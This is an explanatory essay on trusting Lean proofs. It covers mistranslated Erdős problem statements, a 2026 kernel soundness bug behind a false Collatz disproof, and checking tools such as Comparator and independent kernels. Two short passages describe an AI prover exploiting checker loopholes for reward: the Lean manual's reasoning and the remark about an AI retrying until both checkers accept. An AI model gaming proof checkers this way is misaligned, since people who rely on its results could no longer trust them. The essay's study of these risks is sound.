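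Experts had to translate the problems into Lean before AlphaProof could start, but once the translations were right, the correctness of its proofs didn't depend on a reader's judgment. The prose systems needed no translation, but experts had to read every line of their proofs. Which route takes less human work depends on the problem. Stating problem 5 of the 2024 olympiad in Lean took experts more than a day, and AlphaProof never solved it. For Grothendieck's question, however, Buzzard could check the Lean version in minutes without reading the prose.

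## Erdős problems and proofs of the wrong statement

Buzzard could accept the Lean answer to Grothendieck's question without reading its proof because he recognized the statement. A kernel cannot check whether a formal statement matches the claim people have in mind. If the two differ, even a flawless formal proof establishes something else. Much of the evidence on how such mismatches happen, and how people catch them, comes from problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős.

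### A database and its formal copy

Erdős posed thousands of questions in papers and letters, often with a cash prize. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began collecting them on a website. Some were ambiguous, and Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). According to Willems's *Erdős problems in the AI era* (2026), the collection had 1,221 problems on 17 October 2026. People and machines had resolved 576 of them, and 313 of those had a solution in Lean. In late 2025, Alexeev's *Formalization of Erdős problems* counted only 17 problems with a solution in Lean.

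In May 2025 Google DeepMind opened Formal Conjectures, a public collection of mathematical problems stated in Lean, with `sorry` where the proof should go. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), the paper about the project, reports 7,559 statements, including 1,642 open research problems.

Erdős put the idea for each problem in this collection into words, Bloom turned those words into an entry on his website, and a contributor translated the entry into Lean. A mistake at any stage changes the problem, and the kernel checks a proof only against the Lean version.

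### Problem 707

A Sidon set is a set of whole numbers in which no difference between two members occurs twice. For example, {1, 2, 4} is a Sidon set because its differences are 1, 2 and 3. It is also a perfect difference set modulo 7, which means that every remainder from 1 to 6 occurs exactly once as a difference when numbers wrap around at 7, as days of the week do. Subtracting in the other direction gives the remaining 6, 5 and 4. Erdős conjectured that every finite Sidon set is part of a perfect difference set modulo some number v, and he offered $1,000 for a proof or disproof.

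In *Forbidden Sidon subsets of perfect difference sets, featuring a human-assisted proof*, Alexeev and Mixon (2025) showed that {1, 2, 4, 8, 13} is a counterexample. While writing the paper, they found that Marshall Hall had published a different counterexample in 1947, three decades before Erdős first posed the problem. Nobody seemed to have noticed, and they wondered whether Hall's proof contained a flaw. They decided to check it in Lean, which neither knew well, so they had ChatGPT write the code.

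Writing the formal proof took about a week. ChatGPT proved some geometric facts without hints but took days to prove that a finite set whose members come in pairs has an even number of members. That step took 250 lines. The finished file has more than 6,000 lines, which Alexeev and Mixon describe as spaghetti code. An ordinary laptop checks it in under half a minute.

They could ignore the ugliness of the proof but not the statement. Formal Conjectures already had a Lean version of the problem, with one condition missing:

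| | Intended conjecture | Lean version in the collection |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | any finite Sidon set | any finite Sidon set |
| Conclusion | it is part of a perfect difference set modulo some v | it is part of a perfect difference set modulo some v |
| Allowed values of v | 1, 2, 3, … | 0, 1, 2, 3, … |

Arithmetic modulo 0 is ordinary integer arithmetic, so a perfect difference set modulo 0 is an infinite set of integers in which every nonzero integer occurs exactly once as a difference. We can extend any finite Sidon set to such a set. If a difference d is missing, we add x and x + d, with x large enough that no difference repeats, then continue with the next missing difference. The Lean version therefore has an easy proof, although the intended conjecture is false.

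Alexeev and Mixon added the missing condition. Their statement reads:

```lean
def erdos_707 : Prop :=
  ∀ A : Set ℕ, A.Finite → IsSidon A →
    ∃ (B : Set ℤ) (v : ℕ),
      v ≠ 0 ∧ (↑) '' A ⊆ B ∧ IsPerfectDifferenceSetModulo B v
```

The sign ∀ means "for every", and the expression before the last ∧ means that A lies inside B. The final theorem is `¬ erdos_707`, the negation of the conjecture, and it depends only on Lean's three main axioms. With the repaired statement, two people with little knowledge of Lean obtained a proof they could trust, although a language model that often makes mistakes had written nearly all of it.

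### Problem 124

One Friday night in November 2025, Alexeev gave several open Erdős problems to Harmonic's Aristotle. He woke up to an email reporting that Aristotle had solved problem 124.

The problem starts with a few whole numbers called bases, each at least 3. The fractions 1/(d − 1), one for each base d, must add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. Each base has a list of its powers, in this case 1, 3, 9, …; 1, 4, 16, …; and 1, 7, 49, …. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of entries from these lists, using each entry at most once.

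The answer follows from Brown's criterion, a known result. If all the entries are arranged in increasing order, beginning with 1, and no entry exceeds the sum of the earlier ones by more than 1, then every positive whole number is a sum of entries. For any entry x, the powers of each base d that are smaller than x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). Since the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1, the total over all bases is at least x − 1, as the criterion requires.

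Alexeev explains that Stefan Burr, Erdős, Ronald Graham and Winnie Li had formulated a different conjecture in 1996. Erdős changed its conditions when he restated it shortly before his death:

| | 1996 conjecture | Version that Aristotle proved |
|---|---|---|
| Bases | at least 3, fractions adding up to at least 1, no factor common to all | at least 3, fractions adding up to at least 1 |
| Powers allowed | only those from d^k upward, for any chosen k ≥ 1 | all of them, including 1 |
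| Conclusion | every sufficiently large number is a sum of distinct entries | the same |

The easier version is easy because it allows the power 1. Without it, the sum of each base's powers below x drops by 1, so with three bases the estimate falls short by 3 and the argument fails. Bases with a common factor also become a problem, because every remaining power, and therefore every sum, is a multiple of that factor. Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying the solution was easy because Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis.

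News of the solution spread before anyone had resolved this. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a thread that Nguyễn (2025) started on the Lean users' forum, Buzzard asked someone who knew the problem to confirm the statement "before everyone goes crazy." Bloom replied a few hours later that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked this question in at least one source, but that it was the easier of two versions and about as hard as a competition problem. He suggested that Erdős might have meant the hard version and miswritten it. He called this speculation and noted, as evidence against it, that the 1996 paper does not mention the easy solution, so its authors may have overlooked it.

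The Lean statement also had an unintended extra hypothesis, but *Formal Conjectures* reports that Aristotle's proof did not use it. The important difference was therefore between two texts that Erdős had helped write. The website followed the later text, so comparing the Lean statement with the website could not have revealed the difference. Someone had to go back to the 1996 paper to find it.

### One word with three meanings

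Sometimes there is no single intended statement to recover. In May 2026 a Google DeepMind team announced that its agent had tried every open Erdős problem with a statement in Formal Conjectures and resolved nine of the 353. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that these nine were Lean statements from only seven problems, and that the agent had unambiguously resolved four of the seven. For two of the others, it had settled only some of the parts or a variant, so those problems remained open.

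The seventh, problem 741, depends on what "density" means. The density of a set of whole numbers is the fixed value, if there is one, that the share of numbers up to N belonging to the set approaches as N grows. If the share keeps fluctuating, mathematicians can use the highest value it keeps approaching (the upper density) or the lowest (the lower density). DeepMind's agent disproved part of the problem for exact density and proved it for upper density. The question for lower density was still open. All three readings are reasonable, so a person has to decide whether the problem counts as solved. Bloom's website lists it as solved.

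None of this is a flaw in the nine proofs. But solving nine problems is a very different achievement from solving four, and Lean can be used to establish only how many statements were proved.

### Ways a statement goes wrong

*Formal Conjectures* sorts errors by where they arise. The original text may be wrong, it may be right but incomplete, or a person or program may translate a clear text into Lean incorrectly. The error in Problem 124 was in the original text.

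Missing hypotheses are common because mathematicians leave out trivial exceptions that their readers would exclude anyway. Problem 978 is about whether a polynomial f of degree k has infinitely many values f(n) that are (k − 2)-power-free, meaning not divisible by the (k − 2)th power of any prime. For k = 3, only the values 1 and −1 qualify. The answer is also trivially no if one such prime power divides every value of f. After several attempts to formalize the problem in Lean, the website's version gained conditions excluding both cases and any k that is a power of two. Problem 56 was also missing a hypothesis. A genuine counterexample from 1994 involves a parameter equal to 212, but when Alexeev tried to formalize it, Aristotle found a trivial one with parameters as small as 2.

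Lean's conventions can also change what a statement means. In ordinary mathematics, 1/0 is undefined, but Mathlib sets it to 0 so that division always gives a result. Lean users call such results junk values. Because of this one, Lean can prove that some number x satisfies 1/x = 0, by taking x = 0, although the claim is false in ordinary mathematics. Junk values cause no problems if a statement excludes the cases where they occur. The Lean version of problem 480 required m ≠ 0 where it should have required n ≠ 0, and Aristotle found a counterexample that relied on this mistake and a junk value.

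A misleading name can hide an error from a reader. Lean treats `IsSidon` as a label and ignores comments, so its kernel would accept a definition of `IsSidon` that described some other kind of set. Buzzard warned, on the blog that published Alexeev's post, that a definition from a language model may well compile even if it is missing a condition. In a harmless example from the problem 707 file, a comment above the last theorem names the set {1, 2, 4, 8, 13}, but the theorem states only that the conjecture is false. As Alexeev and Mixon note, a reader of the published excerpt can't tell from the code which counterexample the proof uses.

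Even standard notation can mislead. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, gives a two-line example:

```lean
local instance instNatAdd : Add Nat := ⟨Nat.mul⟩
theorem foo : 1 + 0 = 0 := by rfl
```

The first line makes Lean interpret + between whole numbers as multiplication. The kernel therefore receives a proof of the true statement 1 × 0 = 0, but Lean displays the theorem as 1 + 0 = 0. Rute reports that the file passes the usual checks, including a recheck of the compiled proof and the command that lists axioms. The kernel has accepted nothing false, so this is not a soundness bug. Catching the trick requires comparing the theorem with a trusted copy of the statement compiled separately, as the tool Comparator does.

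### How often statements are unfaithful

The most detailed figures come from *Formal Conjectures*, which reports 291 corrected errors across 7,559 statements. That is about 4 per 100 statements, counting only errors that someone has found. More than four fifths of the errors arose in writing the Lean version rather than in the source.

The maintainers audited 100 statements from the first frozen version of the benchmark, using corrections already made, manual checks and language models. They identified 14 as unfaithful and treat this as a lower bound. Seven changed the meaning slightly but were still valid problems, at least as hard as the originals. Four could not be proved as written. The other three weakened the intended claim, so a system could get credit without proving it.

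None of these 100 statements was an open problem. Half were solved research problems, and 43 were tests or basic facts about definitions, which are probably easier to state correctly. The error rate for open problems could therefore be higher, especially since they have no complete proof that could reveal a missing condition. However, only three of the 14 flawed statements could let a proof of a weaker theorem pass, so that risk is much smaller than the total suggests.

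People had also reviewed these statements, so the audit does not measure how often machines make mistakes without human review. The translator behind AlphaProof gives some indication. It got two in five olympiad problems wrong on its first attempt, but that sample was small and newer translators are probably better.

The risk of mistranslation also depends on the subject. *OEIS Open* (2026) tests language models on 492 conjectures from an encyclopedia of integer sequences, which a Gemini-based agent translated into Lean. It argues that the risk is relatively low for such conjectures because they mostly involve integers and elementary operations, without long chains of definitions. This is plausible, and simple statements are also easier to inspect. But problem 707 is about whole numbers and their differences, and its Lean version still contained an error about whether v could be zero.

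### Testing a statement

The most direct test is for an expert to read the statement. Every contribution to Formal Conjectures needs approval from people who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics. Adamczewski and Bloom took 50 of the 68 Erdős conjectures in their benchmark from that collection and produced the other 18 statements with an autoformalization system. Bloom reviewed each of the 18. A reviewer like him knows which version of a problem mathematicians care about, but any given problem has few such reviewers.

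Another approach is to translate the Lean back into prose and compare the result with the original. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) does this for a whole proof that Aristotle wrote, mainly so that more people can read it. Reviewers at Formal Conjectures use language models to compare Lean statements with their sources and flag discrepancies. This test works only if the translator looks up the definitions, because translating `IsSidon` as "Sidon set" produces a match even if the Lean definition is wrong.

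Lean can help check definitions by proving facts about them. Alexeev and Mixon defined a Sidon set as one in which all sums of two members are different, apart from their order. They then proved in Lean that this is equivalent to the definition using differences, and that every perfect difference set is a Sidon set, as it should be. A mistake in either definition would probably have made one of these proofs impossible. Formal Conjectures does this on a large scale, with 2,144 test statements and 608 basic facts about definitions, together more than a third of the collection. But such tests catch only mistakes that affect the facts someone thought to test. Both checks would have succeeded even if Alexeev and Mixon had forgotten to exclude the modulus v = 0, because a perfect difference set modulo 0 is also a Sidon set.

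Automated provers search for mistakes less selectively. DeepMind regularly runs AlphaProof on the collection to look for proofs and disproofs, and people then inspect the results. According to *Formal Conjectures*, this mainly reveals faulty statements. If AlphaProof settles a famous problem in a few lines, the statement is most likely missing a condition. The method is good at finding errors that make a problem easy, such as those in problems 56 and 480, but it is less likely to find errors that leave the problem just as hard, like half of those in the audit.

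### Why a person has to read the statement

A kernel can check a proof against a formal statement, but it cannot check that statement against what Erdős had in mind, which was not formal. Someone could write a second formal version of the problem and prove in Lean that the two are equivalent. This is useful evidence if different people wrote them, since they are unlikely to make the same mistake. But both versions could still omit the same condition, and a person would still have to judge whether either one matched the original question. Using a better kernel, or more of them, would not change this. Prose proofs have the same weakness, as problem 124 shows, because a referee can also check a correct proof of a carelessly worded theorem.

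Reading the statement is still far less work than reading the proof. For problem 707, a reader needs only the four lines above and the few that define a Sidon set and a perfect difference set. Lean can check the more than 6,000 other lines, which include 169 lemmas. A longer proof of the same statement would not give the reader more to read.

How much checking a Lean proof saves depends on whether people already trust the definitions in its statement. In 2025 Buzzard went through recent issues of a leading journal and found that many theorems involved objects common in research that no proof assistant had yet defined. To check a Lean statement about such objects, a reader must first check their definitions, which may rely on other definitions. In the forum thread begun by Rute (2025), *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, Timothy Chow argued that an average referee would find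 it very hard to confirm that a Lean theorem matches some lemma in a new preprint, even if the author were honest and helpful.

Chow thought that famous conjectures were more manageable. Many people can examine a formal version before anyone has a proof, and anyone who later claims a proof must prove that version. In the same thread, Elliot Glazer judged that Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis had already been thoroughly scrutinized. Formal Conjectures had a statement of the Jacobian conjecture before Alpöge announced his counterexample in July 2026, so nobody had written that statement to fit the formal disproof.

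## The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

In July 2026 Lean's kernel accepted an invalid proof. This error differs from the one in the faulty Lean version of problem 707, which has a valid proof of the wrong statement.

The proof was about the Collatz conjecture, which concerns a process that starts with any positive whole number. The process halves the number if it is even, or triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, then repeats this with the result. Starting from 6, it gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture, open for nearly a century, is that every starting number eventually leads to 1. Disproving it requires showing that at least one number never does.

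On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean disproof that he had produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's official kernel and nanoda, a separately written checker, accepted it. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False`, Lean's name for a statement that can never hold. Every statement follows from `False`, so the same method could also have proved that the conjecture is true.

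Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, published a postmortem on 1 August, and skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes it at length. Lean's developers had a fix ready one hour after Gopinathan's report. Joachim Breitner reviewed the fix, and the developers released it in version 4.32.2, dated the same day.

Kumar's file was never a formal proof, because part of it broke Lean's rules. A kernel's acceptance is very good evidence that a formal proof exists, but it is the output of a program. So even someone who insists on a derivation from axioms has to rely on software to recognize such a derivation.

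### What the kernel failed to check

Lean users constantly define new types by listing the ways to build their values. The kernel has to check these definitions as carefully as it checks proofs, because a bad definition can lead to a contradiction. Here is a harmless one:

```lean
inductive Tree where
  | node : List Tree → Tree
```

It defines a tree as something built from a list of smaller trees. An empty list gives a tree with no branches. Logicians call this definition nested because `Tree` appears inside another type, `List`.

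The kernel translates a nested definition into a simpler one before checking it. For `Tree`, it creates an auxiliary type that stands for lists of trees. It copies the two ways of building a list, starting with an empty list and adding an item to the front, and sets the item type to `Tree`.

`List` has one parameter, the type of its items. The instructions for building a list mention this parameter, so whatever someone supplies for it also appears in the copy. Other types have parameters that their building instructions never mention, which programmers call phantom parameters. A type of lengths, for instance, could have the unit as a parameter but store only a number. When the kernel copied such a type, it dropped the expression supplied for the phantom parameter. The kernel checked only the copy, so an expression that broke the typing rules could go unnoticed. The rest of the kernel relies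 on accepted definitions obeying those rules, so accepting one that didn't made it possible to prove `False`.

Ordinary use of Lean doesn't trigger the bug, because the front end, which processes what users type, checks these expressions before it passes a definition to the kernel. To bypass that check, someone has to write a metaprogram (code that runs while Lean processes a file) that sends the definition straight to the kernel. De Moura describes the error as a bug in the implementation, not a flaw in Lean's theory. The theory's rules forbade the definition, but the kernel skipped a check.

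### Check marks and printed axioms

A chapter of the Lean manual recommends different precautions for honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, and malicious ones, whose code tries to mislead people or exploit bugs. It classifies unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. This is sensible, since a model rewarded for every accepted proof may learn to use a loophole even if nobody intended it to.

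The chapter describes four checks of increasing strength. The simplest is to look for two blue check marks beside the theorem in the editor, which mean that the statement is well-formed and that Lean's kernel accepted a proof of it. This catches an unfinished proof, a `sorry` in the theorem itself, and accidental bugs in tactics. It misses a `sorry` in an earlier theorem that the proof uses, so the reader has to trust every imported file.

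The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns of more ordinary mistakes in announced proofs. The file with the main theorem may not be part of the project that Lean builds, in which case Lean has not checked it. An author may also define a statement and forget to prove it. Lean lets anyone define a false statement, such as 2 + 2 = 5.

The second check is the command `#print axioms`, which exposes a `sorry` of that kind and any axioms the author added. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, a joke from the security company Trail of Bits in September 2026, shows why this check is important. It presents a tiny Lean proof of the theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, and the editor gave the proof check marks.

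The trick relied on native evaluation, which lets Lean settle some questions by running compiled code and assuming that the answer is right. This is much faster than calculating in the kernel, but it means that an operation can have two versions, its logical definition and its compiled code. The two versions disagreed for an operation that extracts a piece of text from a given position. If the position was far beyond the end of the text, the logical definition gave an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole text. By using both versions, Trail of Bits could prove that an empty text equals a nonempty one, and from that contradiction they could prove anything.

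The kernel worked correctly, but it accepted the theorem on the false assumption that the compiled code had given the right answer. `#print axioms` listed this assumption as an axiom alongside Lean's three usual ones. Trail of Bits found the disagreement while using GPT-5.6 to review code. Lean's developers fixed a related memory problem about three hours after the report and the disagreement within five days.

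### Rechecking a finished proof

The third check is a program called lean4checker. When Lean builds a project, it stores the finished definitions and proofs in compiled files, and lean4checker runs the contents of these files through the kernel again. This catches mistakes in how Lean passes material to the kernel, for example when it checks several proofs at once. It also catches metaprograms that add a theorem without sending it to the kernel.

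But lean4checker assumes that the compiled files have a valid format, and an attacker could craft one that doesn't. An untrusted project can also contain harmful commands, which is why Buzzard ran OpenAI's code in isolation. If such a command takes over the machine while Lean builds the project, no later check on that machine can be trusted.

The fourth check, comparator, is meant for cases with a lot at stake, such as competitions with large prizes. Lean's *Comparator* explains that its developers wrote it to support a series of AI mathematics competitions. The user writes the theorem in a file of their own, with `sorry` in place of the proof. The solver supplies another file with the same theorem and a proof. Comparator then does the following:

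1. It builds both files in a sandbox, which restricts what their code can do to the rest of the computer, and exports the results as plain data.
2. It compares every definition that the user's statement relies on with the corresponding definition in the solver's file.
3. It checks that the proof uses only the axioms the user permits.
4. It runs the exported proof through the kernel.

The second step defeats the trick of making + mean multiplication. Rute had asked for a tool like this on the Lean users' forum in May 2025, and wanted any failure in it to be treated as seriously as a kernel bug.

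When a user leaves the answer open, Comparator cannot check whether the solver's answer is the kind the user wanted. Suppose a user asks for a statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, hoping for "true" or "false". A solver could supply the Riemann hypothesis itself, with a trivial proof of equivalence. Comparator would accept this, so a person has to look at the answer. The user also has to avoid building the solver's file before running Comparator, because its code could secretly change the user's statement.

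### Why comparator did not help

Comparator runs the proof through the official kernel, so it can't be more reliable than that kernel. Lean's 2026 release notes for version 4.32.2 confirm that the phantom-parameter bug works even through comparator. The bad definition remains in the exported data, and the kernel makes the same omission when it reads that data. Comparing the statements doesn't help, because the bad definition can be in the proof alone. Printing the axioms doesn't help either, because the proof needs no extra ones.

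Patrick Hulin had found another, less serious bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean's release notes for version 4.32.1, dated 22 July 2026, someone could exploit it only by running a malicious metaprogram in the same process as the kernel. Such a program already had cruder ways of faking a proof, and comparator keeps it away from the kernel.

Hulin's bug was also a missing check. Lean hides the contents of an opaque definition from later proofs. Those contents must not include variables that nothing in the definition introduces. The kernel checked this for theorems and ordinary definitions, but not for opaque ones.

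After these two reports, Lean's developers looked for more errors of the same sort. Lean's 2026 release notes for version 4.33.0 list twelve changes to improve the kernel's soundness and robustness, including the two July fixes. Five of them fixed soundness bugs:

| Fixed in | What was wrong | Could it get past comparator? |
|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1, 22 July | no check for leftover variables in opaque definitions | no |
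| 4.32.2, 28 July | no check on phantom parameters in nested definitions | yes |
| 4.33.0, 10 August | failure to recognize some expressions that can stand for the type of all statements | yes |
| 4.33.0, 10 August | possible clashes with names that the kernel gives its auxiliary types | no |
| 4.33.0, 10 August | an error in the module system, which controls what files can use from one another | no |

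The third bug matters because the kernel has special rules for statements. For example, it treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, a rule that would be disastrous if applied to numbers. According to the notes, the two bugs that got past comparator did so only when users relied on the official kernel alone.

### How one proof fooled two checkers

Comparator can also run nanoda, a checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. A false proof then has to get past both nanoda and the official kernel. nanoda examines the expressions that the kernel skipped, so it should have rejected Kumar's file. But the version that accepted the file was a week old and had an unrelated bug.

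That bug involved expressions that extract one part of a structured value, such as the first number in a pair. Each of these expressions names the type that the part comes from, and the old nanoda did not check that name. Kumar's proof had a bad expression of this kind in a place that the official kernel did not check. The old nanoda did check that place but accepted the expression, so this one expression exploited both bugs.

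Jeremy Chen had already reported the bug in nanoda, and a corrected version came out a week before Gopinathan's report. According to the postmortem, Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he cannot rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Breitner suggested that both bugs were found at about the same time because AI models had become good enough to find them. Hulin's discovery and Trail of Bits's joke fit this explanation. Tristan Stérin has also used AI to search for contradictions in Rocq and Lean.

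If Breitner is right, Lean's past record is a poor guide to how many bugs remain. Nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of the previous version, Lean 3, during its history. The kernel may have had no such bugs, or hardly anyone may have looked for them with tools as good as those of 2026.

### Does it help to have many kernels?

In March 2026 de Moura had defended using many independently written kernels. If, for example, each of two kernels wrongly accepted one false proof in a thousand, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would accept only one in a million.

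The July case partly supports him. The false proof passed only because the official kernel and nanoda both failed, and updating either program would have exposed it. De Moura concluded that checking with an independent kernel still works, as long as users keep both programs up to date.

But this argument assumes that false proofs occur at random. An attacker looks for the rare proofs that fool both checkers, and so does an AI system that keeps trying until both accept. Two checkers are still harder to fool than one, but probably by less than the argument suggests.

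Some checkers are also less independent than they look. Mario Carneiro's lean4lean had the same phantom-parameter bug as the official kernel because Carneiro had copied the kernel's treatment of new types. Running the two together would therefore not have exposed Gopinathan's proof of `False`. *Type Checking in Lean 4* points out that users of any external checker still have to trust Lean's logic, the checker's developers, and the compiler or interpreter used to run it. A checker written in a different language from the official kernel can at least avoid relying on the same compiler.

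Breitner and others now compare checkers publicly in the Lean Kernel Arena. By late November 2026, it listed 36 entries, some of them variants of one another, written in languages including COBOL and TeX. The Arena tests them on 97 invalid proofs, 150 valid ones, and 30 borderline cases where either answer is acceptable. Nine entries wrongly accepted at least one invalid proof. The official kernel and nanoda accepted none, though this shows only that they no longer make the mistakes the tests cover. The corrected official kernel also accepts Mathlib, so Mathlib's theorems do not depend on the July bugs.

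### What belongs in a kernel

In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, questions why Lean's kernel does so much. He acknowledges that Isabelle and many other proof assistants have had soundness bugs too, and that someone could discover a new one tomorrow.

Isabelle's version of higher-order logic offers an alternative, in which the kernel has no rule for defining types like `Tree`. A program outside the kernel builds each new type out of simpler ones and proves its properties with the kernel's basic rules. A mistake in this program makes a proof fail instead of allowing a false theorem to be proved. In Lean, the kernel itself translates nested definitions, so a mistake in the translation can make the system unsound.

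In return, Lean's kernel can calculate directly with user-defined types, whereas a system like Isabelle has to justify such calculations with more basic rules. This is useful for computation-heavy proofs, like the reducibility checks in the four color theorem.

The drawback is that anyone who writes a checker for Lean has to reproduce a complicated translation. The arena's results suggest that many checkers get it wrong. Of the nine entries that accepted an invalid proof, seven accepted at least one whose name indicates a nested definition. Some of those entries are probably experiments that nobody relies on, but the official kernel has also mishandled nested definitions. If Lean's developers could move the translation out of the kernel without losing too much speed, every independent checker would become simpler too.

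### Checkers with proofs of their own correctness

Another way to avoid such mistakes is to prove that a checker makes none. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2026) describes a checker written in Lean, so that people can state and prove its correctness in Lean. It can check all of Mathlib and takes 20 to 50 percent longer than the official kernel. Carneiro also wrote out Lean's rules as mathematical definitions and proved that parts of the kernel follow them. In the process, he found a soundness bug, which has since been fixed.

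A correctness proof protects only the parts it covers. In July, lean4lean still had the phantom-parameter bug in the code copied from the official kernel. According to Lean Kernel Arena's page for the checker, it now rejects all 97 invalid proofs but also wrongly rejects seven valid ones. Those seven errors inconvenience users but do not threaten soundness.

Two newer checkers, con-leche (written in Lean) and con-ron (written in Rust), come with proofs of their own soundness. Unlike the arena's 97 tests, these proofs cover every possible input, as does the guarantee for the Coq program that checked the Pythagorean triples proof. But Lean's rules are far more complicated than rules for lists of clauses.

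Neither checker accepts any of the arena's invalid proofs or rejects any of its valid ones. They give no answer on nine tests, three invalid and six valid, which is safe but leaves the user without a result. Two of the invalid tests try to derive `False` from definitions that Lean marks as "unsafe" or "partial" and does not allow in proofs. The proofs of soundness do not appear to make the checkers slow. con-leche checks Mathlib in about half the processor time of the official kernel, and con-ron is faster still.

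The proof that con-leche is sound also has to be checked. If people check it with Lean's official kernel, a bug could in principle make the kernel accept the proof even if it is wrong. This is a minor concern, because the bug would have to affect this one proof, and anyone can run the proof through nanoda and the other checkers. As with Gonthier's proof, users also have to trust the compiler and the processor.

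### What Lean cannot prove about itself

Even a perfect checker can only guarantee that a proof follows Lean's rules. It would still be useless if those rules led to a contradiction. A proof in Lean can't rule this out, because of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. He showed in 1931 that no consistent theory can prove its own consistency if it includes basic arithmetic and has rules a program can check.

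This limits what anyone can prove about a checker. Suppose that Lean, using only its own axioms and rules, could prove that everything a certain checker accepts is true, and that the checker accepts every proof Lean's rules allow. Since `False` is not true, it would follow that the checker accepts no proof of it, and so that Lean's rules allow none. Lean would then have proved its own consistency, which it cannot do if it is consistent.

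There are two ways around this. One is to prove only that the checker follows the rules, without claiming that the rules are consistent. Such a proof is possible in Lean, and it would have exposed the missing check on phantom parameters. The other is to use stronger assumptions to prove that the rules are sound.

Logicians have taken the second route with set theory, whose standard axioms, ZFC, are the usual foundation of mathematics. In earlier work, Carneiro interpreted Lean's types as sets and showed that Lean is consistent if ZFC stays consistent with any finite number of inaccessible cardinals added. An inaccessible cardinal is an infinite size too large to reach by the usual ways of building bigger sets from smaller ones. The sets built below one satisfy all the axioms of ZFC, so ZFC, if consistent, cannot prove that inaccessible cardinals exist.

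Lean needs inaccessible cardinals because it sorts its types into an infinite series of levels, called universes, to avoid paradoxes like that of the set of all sets that don't contain themselves. Each inaccessible cardinal provides enough sets to interpret one more level. Any one proof uses finitely many levels, so it needs only finitely many of these cardinals. Conversely, a contradiction in ZFC with some finite number of inaccessible cardinals would give a contradiction in Lean.

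Carneiro's proof was written in prose. POPL's *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean* (2026), a description of a January talk, says that nobody had yet formalized the proof that this interpretation is sound. A formal version guards against mistakes in the argument, but it still needs an assumption at least as strong as Lean's consistency.

Even if Lean could prove its own consistency, the proof would not be reassuring, because an inconsistent system can prove anything, including its own consistency. Mathematicians trust ZFC mainly because they understand sets and because nobody has found a contradiction in about a century of work. Many set theorists have also studied inaccessible cardinals closely without finding one. This is strong evidence, but it is not a derivation from axioms, and trust in every Lean proof depends on it.

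## Fermat's Last Theorem written out in Lean

Trusting Lean's rules and kernel helps only with proofs written in Lean, and most of mathematics exists only in prose. Deriving an accepted prose proof from the axioms takes a lot of work, and how much this adds depends on how much people doubted the proof beforehand. Peter Scholze, a leading mathematician at the University of Bonn, had real doubts about a proof of his own in 2020, whereas hardly anyone doubted Fermat's Last Theorem when Anthropic's AI agents wrote out a proof of it in Lean in 2026.

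### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

Scholze and Dustin Clausen want to replace topological spaces, the usual setting for continuity and limits, with objects they call condensed sets. Their plan depends on condensed sets being able to handle real functional analysis, which studies infinite-dimensional spaces over the real numbers. The theorem Scholze worried about shows that they can. Quanta Magazine's *Proof Assistant Makes Jump to Big-League Math* reports that he worked out the proof in his head in one week in July 2019, writing almost nothing down. He wrote it up that November.

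Scholze's *Liquid tensor experiment* (2020), his challenge to the Lean community, explains why he wanted a formal proof. He wrote that being 99.9 percent sure was not enough for a theorem this important. He thought nobody else had dared to look at the details of the proof, and every study group he knew of had stopped before reaching them. Other mathematicians would use the theorem without reading its proof, so a mistake could go unnoticed. He also knew that he could be persuasive when he was wrong. In selection exams for the International Mathematical Olympiad, he had twice received full marks for an incorrect solution. Later, top mathematicians accepted his proof of a well-known conjecture before a fatal mistake turned up.

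Johan Commelin, then a postdoctoral researcher in Freiburg, led the formalization. He first stated the theorem in Lean, then split the proof into pieces and posted them on the Lean users' forum, where people volunteered for those that suited them. Bhavik Mehta, a graduate student, spent a week on a single lemma. Scholze answered questions throughout. On 29 May 2021 the team finished the part he was least sure of, which the Lean community's *Liquid Tensor Experiment* describes as a technical condition on a system of complexes (chains of algebraic objects connected by maps). Formalizing the rest of the proof took another year. The Lean community's *Completion of the Liquid Tensor Experiment* (2022) dates the finish to 14 July 2022 and names 18 people besides Scholze who worked on the formalization.

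A presentation on Lean's website mentions only minor corrections and says the team simplified the proof without fully understanding it. Commelin noticed, for example, that the argument did not need the full strength of the Breen–Deligne resolution, whose construction relies on difficult results from topology. A simpler, explicit object was enough. Scholze called Lean "an assistant in navigating through the thick jungle that this proof is." Lean makes such simplifications easier to find because it displays what remains to be proved at each point, so someone can remove an assumption and see which steps fail.

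### What Wiles's paper relies on

Wiles presented his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993. After two months of intensive checking, a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap. Wiles took about a year to repair it, working partly with his former student Richard Taylor. The 129-page proof appeared in May 1995.

It works by contradiction. Every n greater than 2 is divisible by 4 or by an odd prime p, and an nth power is also a pth power if p divides n. So it is enough to rule out solutions for n = 4, as Fermat himself did, and for odd primes. Suppose that a^p + b^p = c^p. From these numbers one can write down the equation

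y² = x(x − a^p)(x + b^p),

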